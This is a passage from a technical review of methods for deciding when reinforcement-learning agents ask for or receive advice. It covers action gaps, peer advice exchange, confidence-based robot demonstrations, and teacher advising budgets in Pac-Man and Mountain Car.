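Differences between action values also depend on how often the learner acts. If a robot makes 100 decisions a second, a bad decision lasts only a hundredth of a second before the robot can correct it. All its actions then have nearly the same value, even if steering well is very important over the whole journey.

Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, illustrated this with a simple control task. The state is a position x on a line, and the action u is a velocity between −1 and 1. Each second costs x² + u², so the learner should move towards zero without going too fast. With little or no discounting and short time steps of length Δt, the action value is approximately

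Q(x, u) ≈ −x² − Δt (x + u)²

The best action is u = −x. At x = 1, the best action is to move at −1 and the worst is to move at +1, and their values differ by 4Δt. The value range is therefore about 0.4 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.0004 with steps of 0.0001 seconds, while the values of different positions still vary by as much as 1. A learner that asks when the range is below 0.01 would never ask at x = 1 with the longer steps and would always ask there with the shorter ones.

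Small differences are also hard to learn. In Baird's simulations, Q-learning needed 1,003 steps to learn this task when each step lasted a hundredth of a second and 96,764 when each lasted a ten-thousandth. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that, under fairly general conditions, the differences between action values shrink in proportion to the time step. If estimation errors do not shrink as well, they eventually outweigh the real differences, and the learner's ranking of the actions becomes unreliable. Tallec and colleagues add that the same problem can arise whenever success depends on many small actions.

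Suppose a learner in a maze is d moves from the exit, each move earns a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. A step towards the exit has a value of −d. A step into a wall wastes one move, so its value is −(d + 1). A step away has a value of −(d + 2), because the learner has to undo it. The range of action values in a cell is never more than 2, even though the values of different cells can differ by hundreds in a large maze. Dayan and Singh made the same comparison in 1995, noting that with a penalty for each move, the relative merits of actions are typically −1, 0 or 1, while values run up to the maximum distance to the goal. With θ = 5, a learner in this maze would ask in every cell, even after it had learned the shortest route.

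*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) studies two tasks in which a single action has little effect on the outcome. In one, the learner balances a simulated bicycle and rides it to a goal a kilometre away. It makes 100 decisions a second, and a successful ride typically takes at least 50,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes. With a poorly chosen threshold, the learner could ask for advice 50,000 times in one ride. In the other task, it plays Atari video games, usually choosing an action 15 times a second.

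Baird's remedy was to learn a rescaled difference called the advantage:

A(x, u) = [Q(x, u) − max Q(x, u′)] ÷ Δt

In the control task, the advantage is approximately −(x + u)², so its range at x = 1 is about 4 however short the time step is. Baird's method of learning advantages took 216 steps with each of the two time steps mentioned above. A learner could apply the confusion criterion to advantages, and its threshold would then not depend on the time step.

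This would not make the answers more valuable, though. With steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, even the worst action at x = 1 is only 0.0004 worse than the best, so a suggestion for a single step can't be worth more than that. The action values are nearly equal because each decision matters very little. If each question carries a fixed penalty, the learner should ask less often and follow each answer for longer. Following the teacher's suggestion for a tenth of a second, instead of taking the worst action, would gain it about 0.4.

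Randomness makes short time steps even harder. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied learners that estimate the whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of just the average. They showed that in some random environments, the difference between two actions' distributions shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the time step. If the time step becomes 100 times shorter, the averages become 100 times closer, but the distributions become only 10 times closer. A learner could then find a clear difference between the distributions and still be unable to tell which action was better. A rule that requested advice only when the distributions were similar could fail to ask in such cases.

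The learning algorithm also affects the size of the differences. Bellemare and colleagues widened them to make the choice of action less sensitive to estimation errors. In one of their methods, adapted from Baird's later work, each update lowers an action's target by a fraction of the gap between that action's value and the best value. A learner that can store its values exactly still ends up with an optimal policy, but with a fraction of 0.9, every gap ends up ten times as large. In the maze, a range of 2 would become 20, and a learner with θ = 5 would go from asking everywhere to asking nowhere, even though the task and the best route are the same.

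### The best case for the rule

The confusion criterion is simple to compute. The learner already has a value for each action, so it only has to subtract one value from another. The learner needs no model of the task or the teacher, and no record of its past visits. Estimating σ requires additional components, such as an ensemble of separately trained value estimates.

There is also a good theoretical argument for asking when action values are close, which builds on a point in Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Suppose the learner knows that none of its estimates is off by more than e. If the gap between its top two estimates is more than 2e, the action with the highest estimate must be the best one, because the errors are too small to have reversed the order, and advice cannot help. If the gap is smaller, the learner's choice may be worse than the best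 action by at most 2e minus the gap, which is largest when the estimates are tied.

A learner that used the top-two gap with θ = 2e would therefore always ask when it was about to make a mistake. It might also ask many needless questions, and it would need a reliable value for e. In the confidently wrong state, the estimate for B is off by 70, so the threshold would have to be 140 to guarantee a question. With that threshold, the learner would ask in all four states in the table.

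Farahmand's main result is more encouraging, since it shows that learners often choose good actions before their value estimates are accurate. If an action is much better than the alternatives, even a rough estimate will identify it, and if it is only slightly better, choosing another loses little reward. Farahmand tested this on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. The error in the estimates shrank by about 5% with each round of updates, while the loss from acting on them shrank by about 9%. At those rates, 50 rounds would reduce the error to 8% of its original size and the loss to less than 1%. A learner that asked for help until its estimates were accurate would therefore ask for much longer than necessary. Under the confusion criterion, it can stop as soon as the actions' estimated values differ enough.

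The rule works best early in training, provided all the action values start out equal. A tie then usually means the learner has had no informative experience in that state. Training gradually resolves the ties that come from ignorance, but ties between equally good actions remain. Suppose the choice of action matters in 900 of a task's 1,000 states. At the start, all 1,000 states have ties, and 90% of them are worth asking about. Once the learner knows what to do in 850 of the 900, ties remain in 150 states, and only a third of them are worth asking about.

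## Asking peers and demonstrators, 2002 to 2009

Clouse's learner had a single trainer that had already finished learning. When several agents learn side by side, none is an expert, so each must decide whom to ask as well as when. Luís Nunes and Eugénio Oliveira developed a method for this called advice exchange, in which agents consult whichever peer is doing best. A few years later, Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso designed robots that ask a human for demonstrations and learn without any reward.

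### Traffic lights that consult each other

*On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) tested the method on simulated traffic lights. Each agent controlled one junction, and no roads connected the junctions. At the start of each light cycle, the agent observed how incoming cars were divided among four lanes and chose what share of the green time to give the north and south lanes. Its score, between 0 and 1, fell as cars took longer to get through.

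The agents used four learning algorithms. The first made random changes to a small neural network and kept those that improved its score. The second, simulated annealing, did the same but sometimes accepted a change that lowered the score, which can help an agent escape a poor solution. The third, an evolutionary algorithm, kept a population of 20 to 30 networks and bred new ones from the best. The fourth was Q-learning with a table of values.

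These agents could not usefully copy each other's internal settings, so they exchanged only states, suggested actions and scores. Each agent regularly announced its best average score for a single epoch, a training period of 50 light cycles. An agent asked for advice when its own average in the current epoch was below about 0.8 times the best score that any peer had announced. If the best peer had announced 0.9, an agent averaging 0.70 would ask and one averaging 0.73 would not. The rule did not depend on how difficult the current state was.

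The agent sent its current state to the top-scoring peer, which reloaded the settings from its best epoch and replied with the share of green time it would choose. The three agents with neural networks treated this reply as the correct answer and adjusted their networks towards it. The Q-learner adjusted the value of the available action closest to the advice, using a version of its usual update that estimated the next state from past experience. Each agent then chose its own action as usual. Bad advice could therefore change an agent's behaviour before it had seen any of the results, unlike in Clouse's method, where the learner had to carry out a suggestion and see the reward before changing its values.

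Nunes and Oliveira ran 30 preliminary trials under varying conditions, too few for a proper statistical comparison. Agents that exchanged advice usually came close to the best agent's score within a few epochs and improved only slightly after that. In one trial, the simulated annealing agent found a much better solution, and the scores of the random-change and Q-learning agents soon rose by more than 10%. Agents that exchanged advice achieved better final scores less often than the researchers had expected, and agents learning alone sometimes overtook them. But agents learning alone were more likely to get stuck at a low score for the rest of a trial.

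The most serious problem was bad advice from agents with high scores. Some agents had a lucky start and never experienced heavy traffic, so they had not learned to handle it, but their scores still made them the preferred advisers. Even late in training, Q-learners gave advice about states they had never visited. Nunes and Oliveira concluded that bad advice or blind reliance could hinder learning, "sometimes beyond recovery". Their asking rule made this more likely, since an agent struggling with traffic jams would ask often and might well ask the peer that had seen the fewest jams.

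In the journal version of the paper, Nunes and Oliveira (2003) reported that advice sped up early learning more often than it disrupted it, and suggested that this was an advantage of mixing different algorithms. In *Learning From Multiple Sources in Heterogeneous Groups of Agents*, Nunes (2005) later found that exchanging information improved speed, performance and reliability, but that mixed groups did not bring the extra gains he had expected. He thought this was mainly because agents that could communicate were already close to optimal in most of his tests, which left little room for improvement.

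### Asking when the best moves are close

In a 2005 chasing game, Oliveira and Nunes had agents ask for advice when their best n moves were nearly equal in value. Each arena was a grid that wrapped around at the edges, with two predators and one prey. The prey fled from the nearest predator but stood still one turn in ten. A predator received a reward of 1 for a catch and otherwise up to 0.1, depending on how close it was to the prey. A quarter of its total reward came from its partner's result.

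The rule applied only after an agent had made some progress, so it was little used early in training, when nearly equal action values are most likely to be a sign of ignorance. Agents first explored alone. An agent that then lagged well behind its best peer became a "novice" and asked for advice on every move. Once its performance was close enough to its adviser's, it asked only when its choice was unclear or a peer reported better results from the same state.

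In some groups, all the predators used Q-learning or all used an evolutionary algorithm, while in the rest, half used each. Some groups could also consult hand-coded agents that always headed for the prey. Oliveira and Nunes ran 11 trials of 9,000 epochs for each arrangement, with 150 turns per epoch, and then tested the agents for 1,000 epochs without learning or advice. The table gives the average combined reward of the best team's two predators.

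| Grid | Algorithm | No exchange | Peers with same algorithm | Mixed peers | Mixed peers and hand-coded agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | Q-learning | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.401 |
| 10 by 10 | Evolutionary | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| 20 by 20 | Q-learning | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.230 | 0.239 |
| 20 by 20 | Evolutionary | 0.233 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.241 |

On each grid, the algorithm that did worse without advice gained the most from it. On the small grid, advice from mixed peers raised the evolutionary teams' score by 29%. The Q-learners, which had already learned to drive the prey towards each other, gained nothing. On the large grid, the Q-learners gained 15% from mixed peers and 19% when they could also consult the hand-coded agents.

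These results support advice exchange as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the best-n rule. No group asked the same number of questions at random moments, and the novices' constant requests may account for much of the gain.

The way the Q-learners learned from advice also affected how often they asked for it. In this game, an advised agent raised the value of the suggested move and lowered the values of the other eight by about a ninth as much each. If it raised one value by 0.09 and lowered the rest by 0.01, each suggestion would widen the gap by 0.1. Only rewards could widen the gap in Clouse's method, but here the agent would stop asking after a few identical suggestions, even if none of them had led to more reward.

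Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly how advice can reduce exploration. The agents controlled traffic lights at pairs of connected junctions, with traffic based on counts from Lisbon, and asked for advice when a peer expected more reward in the current state than they did. Among the evolutionary agents, advice raised the average score from 0.228 to 0.246 and roughly halved the spread of scores, but the best agent's score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. Advice seems to have helped the weaker agents leave local maxima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, but no agent then found the better solutions that some had reached without advice.

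### Robots that ask for demonstrations

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first appeared in 2009) cites Clouse's rule as an earlier way of deciding when to ask. The robot in this paper learns by imitating a teacher, without a reward. It trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, which predicts the action the teacher would choose in each state and gives a confidence score for that prediction.

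Before each action, the robot asks for a demonstration if its confidence is too low or if the current state is too far from the nearest state in which it has seen one. After asking, it pauses until the teacher selects an action or the situation changes to one it can handle. When the teacher answers, the robot adds the state and the action to its examples, retrains the classifier, updates the confidence and distance thresholds, and carries out the action. At the start of training, the thresholds are set so that the robot always asks.

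For the distance check, the robot averages the distance from each demonstrated state to its nearest neighbour and sets the threshold at three times that average. If the average is 2 units, the robot asks whenever it is more than 6 units from every demonstrated state. Confidence alone would not be enough, because a classifier can be very confident about states unlike any it has seen. Chernova and Veloso give the example of demonstrations that form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers would be most confident in the middle of the ring, where they have no examples. The distance check catches such cases. Amir and colleagues later tested a similar rule based on unfamiliarity in Pac-Man.

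To set its confidence threshold, the robot trains the classifier on some of the demonstrations and tests it on the rest. The threshold is the classifier's average confidence when it was wrong. If it made three mistakes, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the robot will ask whenever confidence is 0.7 or lower, so it would still act alone in a case like the third mistake. A threshold of 0.8 would be safer but would lead to more questions. The robot calculates a separate threshold for each region of states that the classifier treats as a group, since a level of confidence that is reliable in one region may not be in another.

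Neither check helps when the robot is confident but wrong in a familiar situation. Chernova and Veloso therefore let the teacher watch the robot and correct a mistake afterwards by naming the action it should have taken. The complete method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, combines these corrections with the robot's requests for help.

They tested it on a simulated motorway, where the robot drove at 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. All versions started with the same 300 demonstrations, which are included in the totals below. The collision rate is the share of time the trained robot spent touching another car in a test drive. Driving straight ahead in the middle lane would give a rate of 30%.

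| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, with automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot with automatic thresholds, plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

After the initial demonstrations, the robot with automatic thresholds asked 204 questions, compared with 708 for the robot with a fixed threshold, even though the researchers had picked the best fixed value they could find. The robot with automatic thresholds also drove slightly better. Its advantage may not be typical, because the experiment's only teacher was one of the researchers. The researchers did not test the distance check separately, so its contribution is unclear.

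Corrections were necessary to eliminate collisions. With corrections alone, the robot needed 156 fewer demonstrations than with the complete method, but it had 278 collisions during training instead of 188. Asking for help thus required about 1.7 extra demonstrations for each collision it prevented. That would be well worth it for a real car but might not be worth the teacher's time in a simulator. Relying on corrections alone also requires the teacher to watch constantly.

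### Two kinds of tie

Similar classifier scores for two actions mean that the robot can't confidently predict which one the demonstrator would choose, while similar action values mean that the two actions have about the same expected reward. The two kinds of tie can occur in different states.

Suppose a robot is heading straight for a post, and its teacher steers left half the time and right the other half. The classifier is split evenly between left and right, so the robot asks for help. A reinforcement learner might value left and right at 5 each and hitting the post at −50. Its value range is 55, so it probably wouldn't ask under Clouse's rule, but it would if it used the gap between its top two values. Now suppose the robot is on open floor, where every direction is equally good but the teacher always turns left out of habit. The classifier confidently predicts left, so the robot doesn't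 ask. A reinforcement learner would ask, because its action values are all nearly equal.

Classifier confidence has the practical advantage of not depending on the scale of the rewards. However, it reflects only how likely a mistake is, not how much reward it would lose. Dearden and colleagues had shown that the chance of a mistake alone is a poor guide to the value of a question.

Both kinds of learner can keep asking about choices that don't matter. In the post example, each new demonstration adds another left or right to the same mixture, so the classifier never becomes confident. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* describes the same problem when two teachers prefer different actions, which makes the learner appear uncertain and may lead it to ask redundant questions.

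Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, found a way to stop these questions. If a cluster of similar low-confidence states contains more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, the robot treats all those actions as acceptable and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the teacher chose each. Chernova tested this with recorded demonstrations of a humanoid robot walking around a post. The change raised the share of runs in which the robot learned to act confidently in every state from 20% to 90%, and reduced the average number of demonstrations it used from 100 to 67.

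A reinforcement learner could similarly treat variation in a teacher's answers as evidence that a tie is harmless. But the answers may vary for other reasons. If a faulty sensor makes a situation where the robot must go left look the same as one where it must go right, the robot will treat both actions as acceptable and sometimes choose the wrong one without asking.

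## Who should decide when advice is given: experiments of 2013 and 2016

Clouse's learner decides when to ask using value estimates that it is still learning. A trained teacher has better estimates, so in 2013 Torrey and Taylor gave the decision to the teacher and reversed the rule. Their teacher computes the value range from its own action values and gives advice when the range is large. In 2016, Amir and colleagues compared the two rules in the same game and measured how much the teacher had to watch the learner under each.

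### State importance

Torrey and Taylor's teacher has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. It observes the learner's states and actions but has no access to the learner's values. In each state, it uses its own values to compute the value range, which Torrey and Taylor call the state importance.

The calculation is the same as Clouse's, but it means something different when applied to a trained teacher's values. If those values are nearly equal, it is probably because any action will do. A large range means that the right action gains a lot or a wrong one loses a lot, as in the tense moments of a game.

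For a teacher that knows the true values in the four invented states described earlier, the importance is 70 in the unvisited state, 0 in the indifferent state, 70 in the confidently wrong state and 150 in the state with one disaster. If the teacher advises when importance is at least 50, it will stay silent in the indifferent state, where Clouse's learner would have asked for advice needlessly. It will also correct the confidently wrong learner, which would never have asked. However, it will waste advice in the state with one disaster, because the learner there already prefers the best action.

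That waste arises because the range compares the best action with the worst. According to *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, this amounts to assuming that the learner would otherwise take the worst action available. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) make a milder assumption, defining the true criticality of a moment as the reward an agent would lose on average if it acted at random for the next n steps. They use the gap between the best and worst actions as a quick substitute, but warn that it can overestimate or underestimate true criticality.

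The two measures of importance differ widely in the earlier grid example. Beside the cliff, the value range is 65, but one random move loses only 16.3 on average because three of the four moves are safe. In the room with one exit, the range is 4.1 and the average loss is 3.05. The cliff is about 16 times as important as the room by value range, but only about five times as important by average loss.

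A rough measure can still be useful for deciding which moments need attention. Grushin and colleagues used the gap between action values to estimate safety margins, meaning the number of random actions an agent could take before its expected loss passed a set limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins.

### Four ways to spend an advice budget

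Torrey and Taylor allowed the teacher a fixed number of suggestions, n, and compared four ways of using them:

- **Early advising:** the teacher advises in the first n states the learner meets.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher advises when the state importance is at least t, until the budget runs out. With t = 0, this is the same as early advising.
- **Mistake correcting:** the learner announces its next action, and the teacher advises only if the state is important enough and the teacher would have chosen differently.
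- **Predictive advising:** the teacher follows the same rule but has to guess the learner's next action. It uses a classifier, which it retrains after each episode on the moves the learner has just made.

With mistake correcting, the teacher never wastes advice on a learner that was already about to take the suggested action, but the learner has to announce each action in advance. A person playing a video game, for instance, is unlikely to announce every move to a hint system. With predictive advising, the teacher guesses the learner's next action instead, and some wrong guesses can waste advice or leave a mistake uncorrected.

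Almost all training took place without advice. The advice budget was 1,000 suggestions in Pac-Man and 100 in Mountain Car, fewer than the number of moves in one well-played episode of either task. Learners without a teacher needed about 100 or 300 episodes to master Mountain Car, depending on how finely they divided the car's position and speed. They needed 400 to 800 episodes in Pac-Man, according to an extended version of the study, *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014).

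The researchers used pessimistic starting values throughout because, with so few suggestions, each one needed a lasting effect. As the earlier grid example showed, a learner with pessimistic values keeps choosing an advised action without being told again, while one with optimistic values turns to actions it has not tried. A teacher correcting an optimistic learner's mistakes would have to use another suggestion each time the learner returned to the same state.

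### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Each learning curve averaged at least 30 trials. The researchers paused training every few episodes to test the learner without advice or exploration, then compared the areas under the curves at the 5% significance level. For each pairing of teacher and learner, they tried ten thresholds and reported the best one.

In the table, "crude" and "better" refer to the two descriptions of Pac-Man mentioned earlier, which limited agents to about 2,600 and 3,800 points per episode. "Coarse" and "fine" refer to how agents divided the states in Mountain Car. The last column lists the rules that did not differ significantly from one another.

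| Task | Teacher and learner | Threshold | Correct predictions | No significant difference between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Both Sarsa, crude | 50 | 79% | Mistake correcting, predictive |
| Pac-Man | Both Sarsa, better | 200 | 86% | Early, no advice |
| Pac-Man | Q-learning teacher, Sarsa learner, both crude | 20 | 80% | Early, importance |
| Pac-Man | Sarsa teacher, Q-learning learner, both crude | 100 | 81% | Mistake correcting, predictive |
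| Pac-Man | Better teacher, crude learner | 100 | 61% | None |
| Pac-Man | Crude teacher, better learner | 250 | 86% | Importance, early, no advice |
| Mountain Car | Both Sarsa, fine | 175 | 45% | Predictive, early |
| Mountain Car | Both Q-learning, coarse | 180 | 52% | Predictive, early, no advice |
| Mountain Car | Coarse teacher, fine learner | 120 | 59% | Predictive, early |
| Mountain Car | Fine teacher, coarse learner | 175 | 44% | Importance, predictive |

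Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising in Pac-Man. Importance advising differed significantly from early advising in eight of the ten pairings, though its advantage was usually small. The best-of-ten procedure probably overstates this advantage a little, since early advising has no threshold to tune and so got only one attempt. Predictive advising worked well in Pac-Man as long as its predictions were good. In Mountain Car, its predictions were right only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing, and it did no better than early advising in three of the four pairings.

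Learners using Sarsa gained more from advice than those using Q-learning. Torrey and Taylor suggest this is because both algorithms treat advice as a form of exploration, and Sarsa takes more account of exploration in its updates.

How long the advice budget should last depended on the learner. Crude learners in Pac-Man did best when the teacher gave most of its advice in the first ten episodes. When teacher and learner both had the better description, the most effective teachers spread their advice over 20 episodes with importance advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

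*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* repeated the Pac-Man comparison, again with a budget of 1,000 suggestions and 30 trials, and its scores show the size of the gains. The teacher had the better description in both cases. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 training episodes and the number of episodes the budget lasted.

| Rule | Crude learner: score | Budget lasted | Better learner: score | Budget lasted |
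|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 20 | 3,430 | 240 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 10 | 3,162 | 30 |
| Early advising | 1,910 | 2 | 3,113 | 2 |
| No advice | 1,485 | n/a | 3,080 | n/a |

Timing was secondary for crude learners, because early advising gained 425 points compared with 601 for mistake correcting. For better learners, timing accounted for most of the gain. Early advising gained 33 points and importance advising 83, neither a significant improvement, while mistake correcting gained 350. To be much use to these learners, a teacher had to know when they were about to make a mistake as well as how much was at stake.

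Taylor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small combat exercise from the strategy game StarCraft, with only 50 suggestions and 15 trials. The learner controlled a soldier that could win only by shooting its enemy from behind a barrier. With a good teacher, mistake correcting did best, and early and importance advising both beat no advice but did not differ significantly from each other. With a poor teacher, mistake correcting again did best. However, the learners settled on walking up to the enemy and dying quickly, which avoided the penalty for each further step and made the winning strategy much harder to discover.

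The same researchers tried replacing the range with the variance of the teacher's action values, or with their average distance from the mean, because the range ignores every action except the best and the worst. Neither measure did significantly better. In the Pac-Man test, the threshold mattered more than the choice of measure. When they raised the threshold from 100 to 250, the teacher gave so little advice that the learner did about as well as one learning alone.

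### Clouse's rule against its opposite

Mistake correcting requires the teacher to watch every move until the budget runs out. Amir and colleagues wanted to reduce this work by letting the learner decide when the teacher should look. They first compared rules in which the teacher alone or the learner alone decides when advice is given.

The researchers used Pac-Man with the better description and Sarsa learners that had already trained alone for 100 episodes. They paused training every 100 episodes to test the learners and averaged the results of 30 trials. The seven rules were as follows.

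| Rule | Who decides | When the teacher advises |
|---|---|---|
| Early Advising | Teacher | In every state |
| Early Correcting | Teacher | When the learner's intended action is wrong |
| Advise Important | Teacher | When the teacher's value range is above 200 |
| Correct Important | Teacher | When the teacher's value range is above 200 and the intended action is wrong |
| Ask Important | Learner | When the learner's value range is above 50 |
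| Ask Uncertain | Learner | When the learner's value range is below 30 |
| Ask Unfamiliar | Learner | When the nearest state visited before is further away than average |

Advise Important and Correct Important are Torrey and Taylor's importance advising and mistake correcting under new names. Ask Uncertain is Clouse's confusion criterion, and Ask Unfamiliar adapts the distance check Chernova and Veloso used in their robots.

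After 200 episodes with a teacher, learners using the Correct Important rule averaged 3,055.64 points, compared with 2,688.03 for the next best rule. All seven rules did clearly better than no advice, but the lead of Correct Important was the only significant difference among them.

This result is disappointing for Clouse's rule, but it is also odd, because Ask Important and Ask Uncertain are almost exact opposites. With thresholds of 50 and 30, no state can trigger both, yet the researchers could not tell their results apart. Perhaps learners benefited from receiving some advice, and it mattered little which half-trained estimates prompted it. Large variation in scores between trials may also have hidden real differences. At this stage, no group asked at random moments, so the comparison does not show whether either rule was better than chance.

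### What it costs to watch

Amir and colleagues measured teacher attention by counting both the states the teacher had to assess before the budget ran out and the episodes this took.

Correct Important produced the best results, but it required the teacher to assess 72,382 states, more than 11 times as many as any rule in which the learner decides. The most demanding of those rules, Ask Unfamiliar, required 6,359. Correct Important also kept the teacher occupied for longer, because it used the budget only on important mistakes. Every other rule used up the budget in fewer than 40 episodes, and Early Correcting did so in 10.

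The paper says in one passage that Correct Important took 90 episodes and in another that it took 50. The second passage compares it with a joint rule that took 140, and the paper later refers to a "50 episode gap" between the two rules. The correct figure is probably 90, which is 50 less than 140, and the gap was probably entered by mistake as the duration.

### Deciding jointly

Under the joint rules, the learner first decides whether to call the teacher. The teacher then advises only if the state is important and the learner's intended action is wrong. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the learner no longer needs any, then waits for the next call.

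Ask Important worked well as the learner's half of this arrangement. Learners scored on average 18.5 points more than with Correct Important alone, a statistically significant but trivial difference. The teacher assessed 11% fewer states, 64,711 instead of 72,382. Teaching took 140 episodes instead of about 90, however, so the teacher assessed an average of roughly 460 states per episode instead of 800. A passenger in a self-driving car might well prefer the joint rule, while an expert visiting a laboratory would want to finish sooner.

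The learner called the teacher in about half of all states, so its test for importance was not very selective. To check whether the test helped, the researchers had other learners call the teacher at random with a probability of 0.5. These learners did significantly worse, and their teachers had to assess more states over a longer period. The half-trained learner's value range was therefore a useful guide to which states were important. Many of its calls were unnecessary, but the teacher could reject those at a glance, and the learner missed few of the important states.

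Ask Uncertain had the opposite weakness. Combined with the same teacher's check, it did better than no advice but significantly worse than calling the teacher at random, and it took more of the teacher's attention. The learner received advice only in states where its own value range was below 30 and the teacher's was above 200. If the learner's values resemble the teacher's at all, few states meet both conditions.

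To see why this is worse than chance, suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 states are important. A learner that calls at random half the time gets the teacher to look at 500 states, 50 of them important, or ten states for each important one. If Ask Uncertain leads to 300 calls and only five come from important states, the teacher looks at 60 states for each important one. The learner receives less advice early on, when it would help most, and the budget takes far longer to run out.

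In principle, the few states that do meet both conditions are excellent moments for advice, since a lot is at stake and the learner does not know it. Such states were probably rare here because of how the learner computed its values. Each value was a weighted sum of seven features of the situation after a move, plus a constant. The constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another, so the difference between actions a and b is

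Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = w₁[f₁(s, a) − f₁(s, b)] + … + w₇[f₇(s, a) − f₇(s, b)]

where the f's are the features and the w's are the weights. The weights are the same in every state, so the value range does not depend on how often the learner has visited a particular state. It can be small because the weights are still small, as they may be at the start of training, or because the moves lead to similar situations. After 100 episodes of training, the second reason is much likelier. As explained earlier, the confusion criterion works best at the very beginning, when ties mostly come from ignorance, and these learners were past that point before they could ask their first question.

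Ask Unfamiliar also did worse than random calling when combined with the teacher's check. Amir and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar state is not necessarily important, and that a better measure of similarity between states would probably have to be designed for the task.

### Learners with different training

The researchers also varied how much the learners had trained before teaching began. When learners had trained alone for 300 episodes instead of 100, the rules ranked in much the same order, but advice helped less because there was less left to improve. Sharing the decision became much more worthwhile, as the joint rule with Ask Important now saved the teacher 92,163 looks compared with Correct Important, up from 7,671, and lengthened the teaching period by only ten episodes. A better-trained learner estimates more accurately which states are important, so it makes better decisions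 about when to ask. It also makes fewer serious mistakes, so a teacher that must watch constantly to find them takes longer to use up its advice budget.

In another experiment, learners first trained for 150 episodes without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time. When the pellets appeared, learners without a teacher did not improve. They had settled on low weights for the pellet features and so never learned to seek the pellets. Learners that received advice improved quickly.

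Ask Important was again the best choice for the learner's half of a joint rule, but the other two did relatively better than before. After 400 episodes, learners using Ask Uncertain were ahead of those using Ask Unfamiliar, although Ask Unfamiliar took significantly less of the teacher's attention. The formula above may explain why Clouse's rule did better here. If the learner has not yet learned what pellets are worth, the weights related to them are close to zero. Moving towards a pellet and moving away from it then have similar values, so the learner asks. The teacher knows what a pellet is worth and considers the same state important.

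A final comparison tested how much the results depended on the learner announcing its intended action. Without this information, the teacher had to advise in every important state it looked at, and learners did significantly worse under both the teacher-led and the joint rules. The teacher gave less attention overall, but only because it used up its budget sooner, often on moves the learner would have got right.

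### Thresholds, and mistakes that cannot be undone

Amir and colleagues set their thresholds by experiment and reported one for each rule. Ask Uncertain's threshold of 30 is 15% of the reward for eating a ghost, and a different value might have changed its ranking. A fixed threshold is also awkward for any rule based on the learner's own action values, because the typical range of those values changes during training.

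Later researchers have found ways to avoid setting thresholds by hand. *Inter-agent Transfer Learning in Communication-constrained Settings* (Boksi and Ravindran, 2024) adapted Ask Important for learners that use neural networks. The learner asked for advice when its value range was at least as large as the average since its network was last updated. It had an advice budget equal to 10% of its training steps and replayed the advised moves from a separate memory. In a task where a spacecraft must land safely, it reached the target score after about 1,300 episodes. A learner that used the same budget at the start took 1,900, and one without advice took 3,000. The order was the same in two other tasks, though with only five runs in each.

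These results support waiting to ask until the range is large rather than asking straight away, but Boksi and Ravindran did not test Clouse's rule or random asking. Their learner also asks partly on a schedule, because the threshold returns to zero after each update and the next state then triggers a question no matter how small its range is.

A teacher can also learn when to advise. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, one version of the teacher learned when to use its advice budget by receiving a reward equal to the value range in that state for each suggestion. It did about as well as importance advising with a tuned threshold, scoring 2,048 against 2,027 with crude learners and 3,116 against 3,162 with better ones. However, it first needed 500 practice sessions, or between 9,000 and 11,500 episodes of watching other learners.

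Amir and colleagues suggested that a learner might instead work out which states are important from the teacher's responses to its calls. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) developed a similar idea for agents that learn by imitation, without rewards. A person first watches the agent and takes over when necessary. The agent uses these episodes to train a function that scores its actions, with a target of −1 for actions that match the person's and +1 for those that clearly differ. It then asks for help whenever the score of its next action is too high. The function also learns to predict trouble a few steps ahead, and its scores fall as the agent improves, so the agent asks less often.

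In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues compared this score with a common measure of uncertainty, the variance of the agent's actions. Variance did not prompt a request for help when a car in front suddenly turned right, but it did on a curve the agent could already handle. Ask Uncertain had failed in the same two ways in Pac-Man. Overall, the new method did 40% better than a leading uncertainty-based method on human effort and speed of learning. The question of who should decide remains unsettled. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still lists requests by the robot and takeovers by the human as alternatives that differ in safety and in how much effort they require from the expert.

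The larger limitation of the 2016 study is that it used only one game, Pac-Man, which suits state importance unusually well. A wrong turn can end the episode at once, so a few states matter far more than the rest. Amir and colleagues expect the same to be true of driving, but not of tasks where the agent can easily undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory. They think rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity are likely to be more useful for those tasks.

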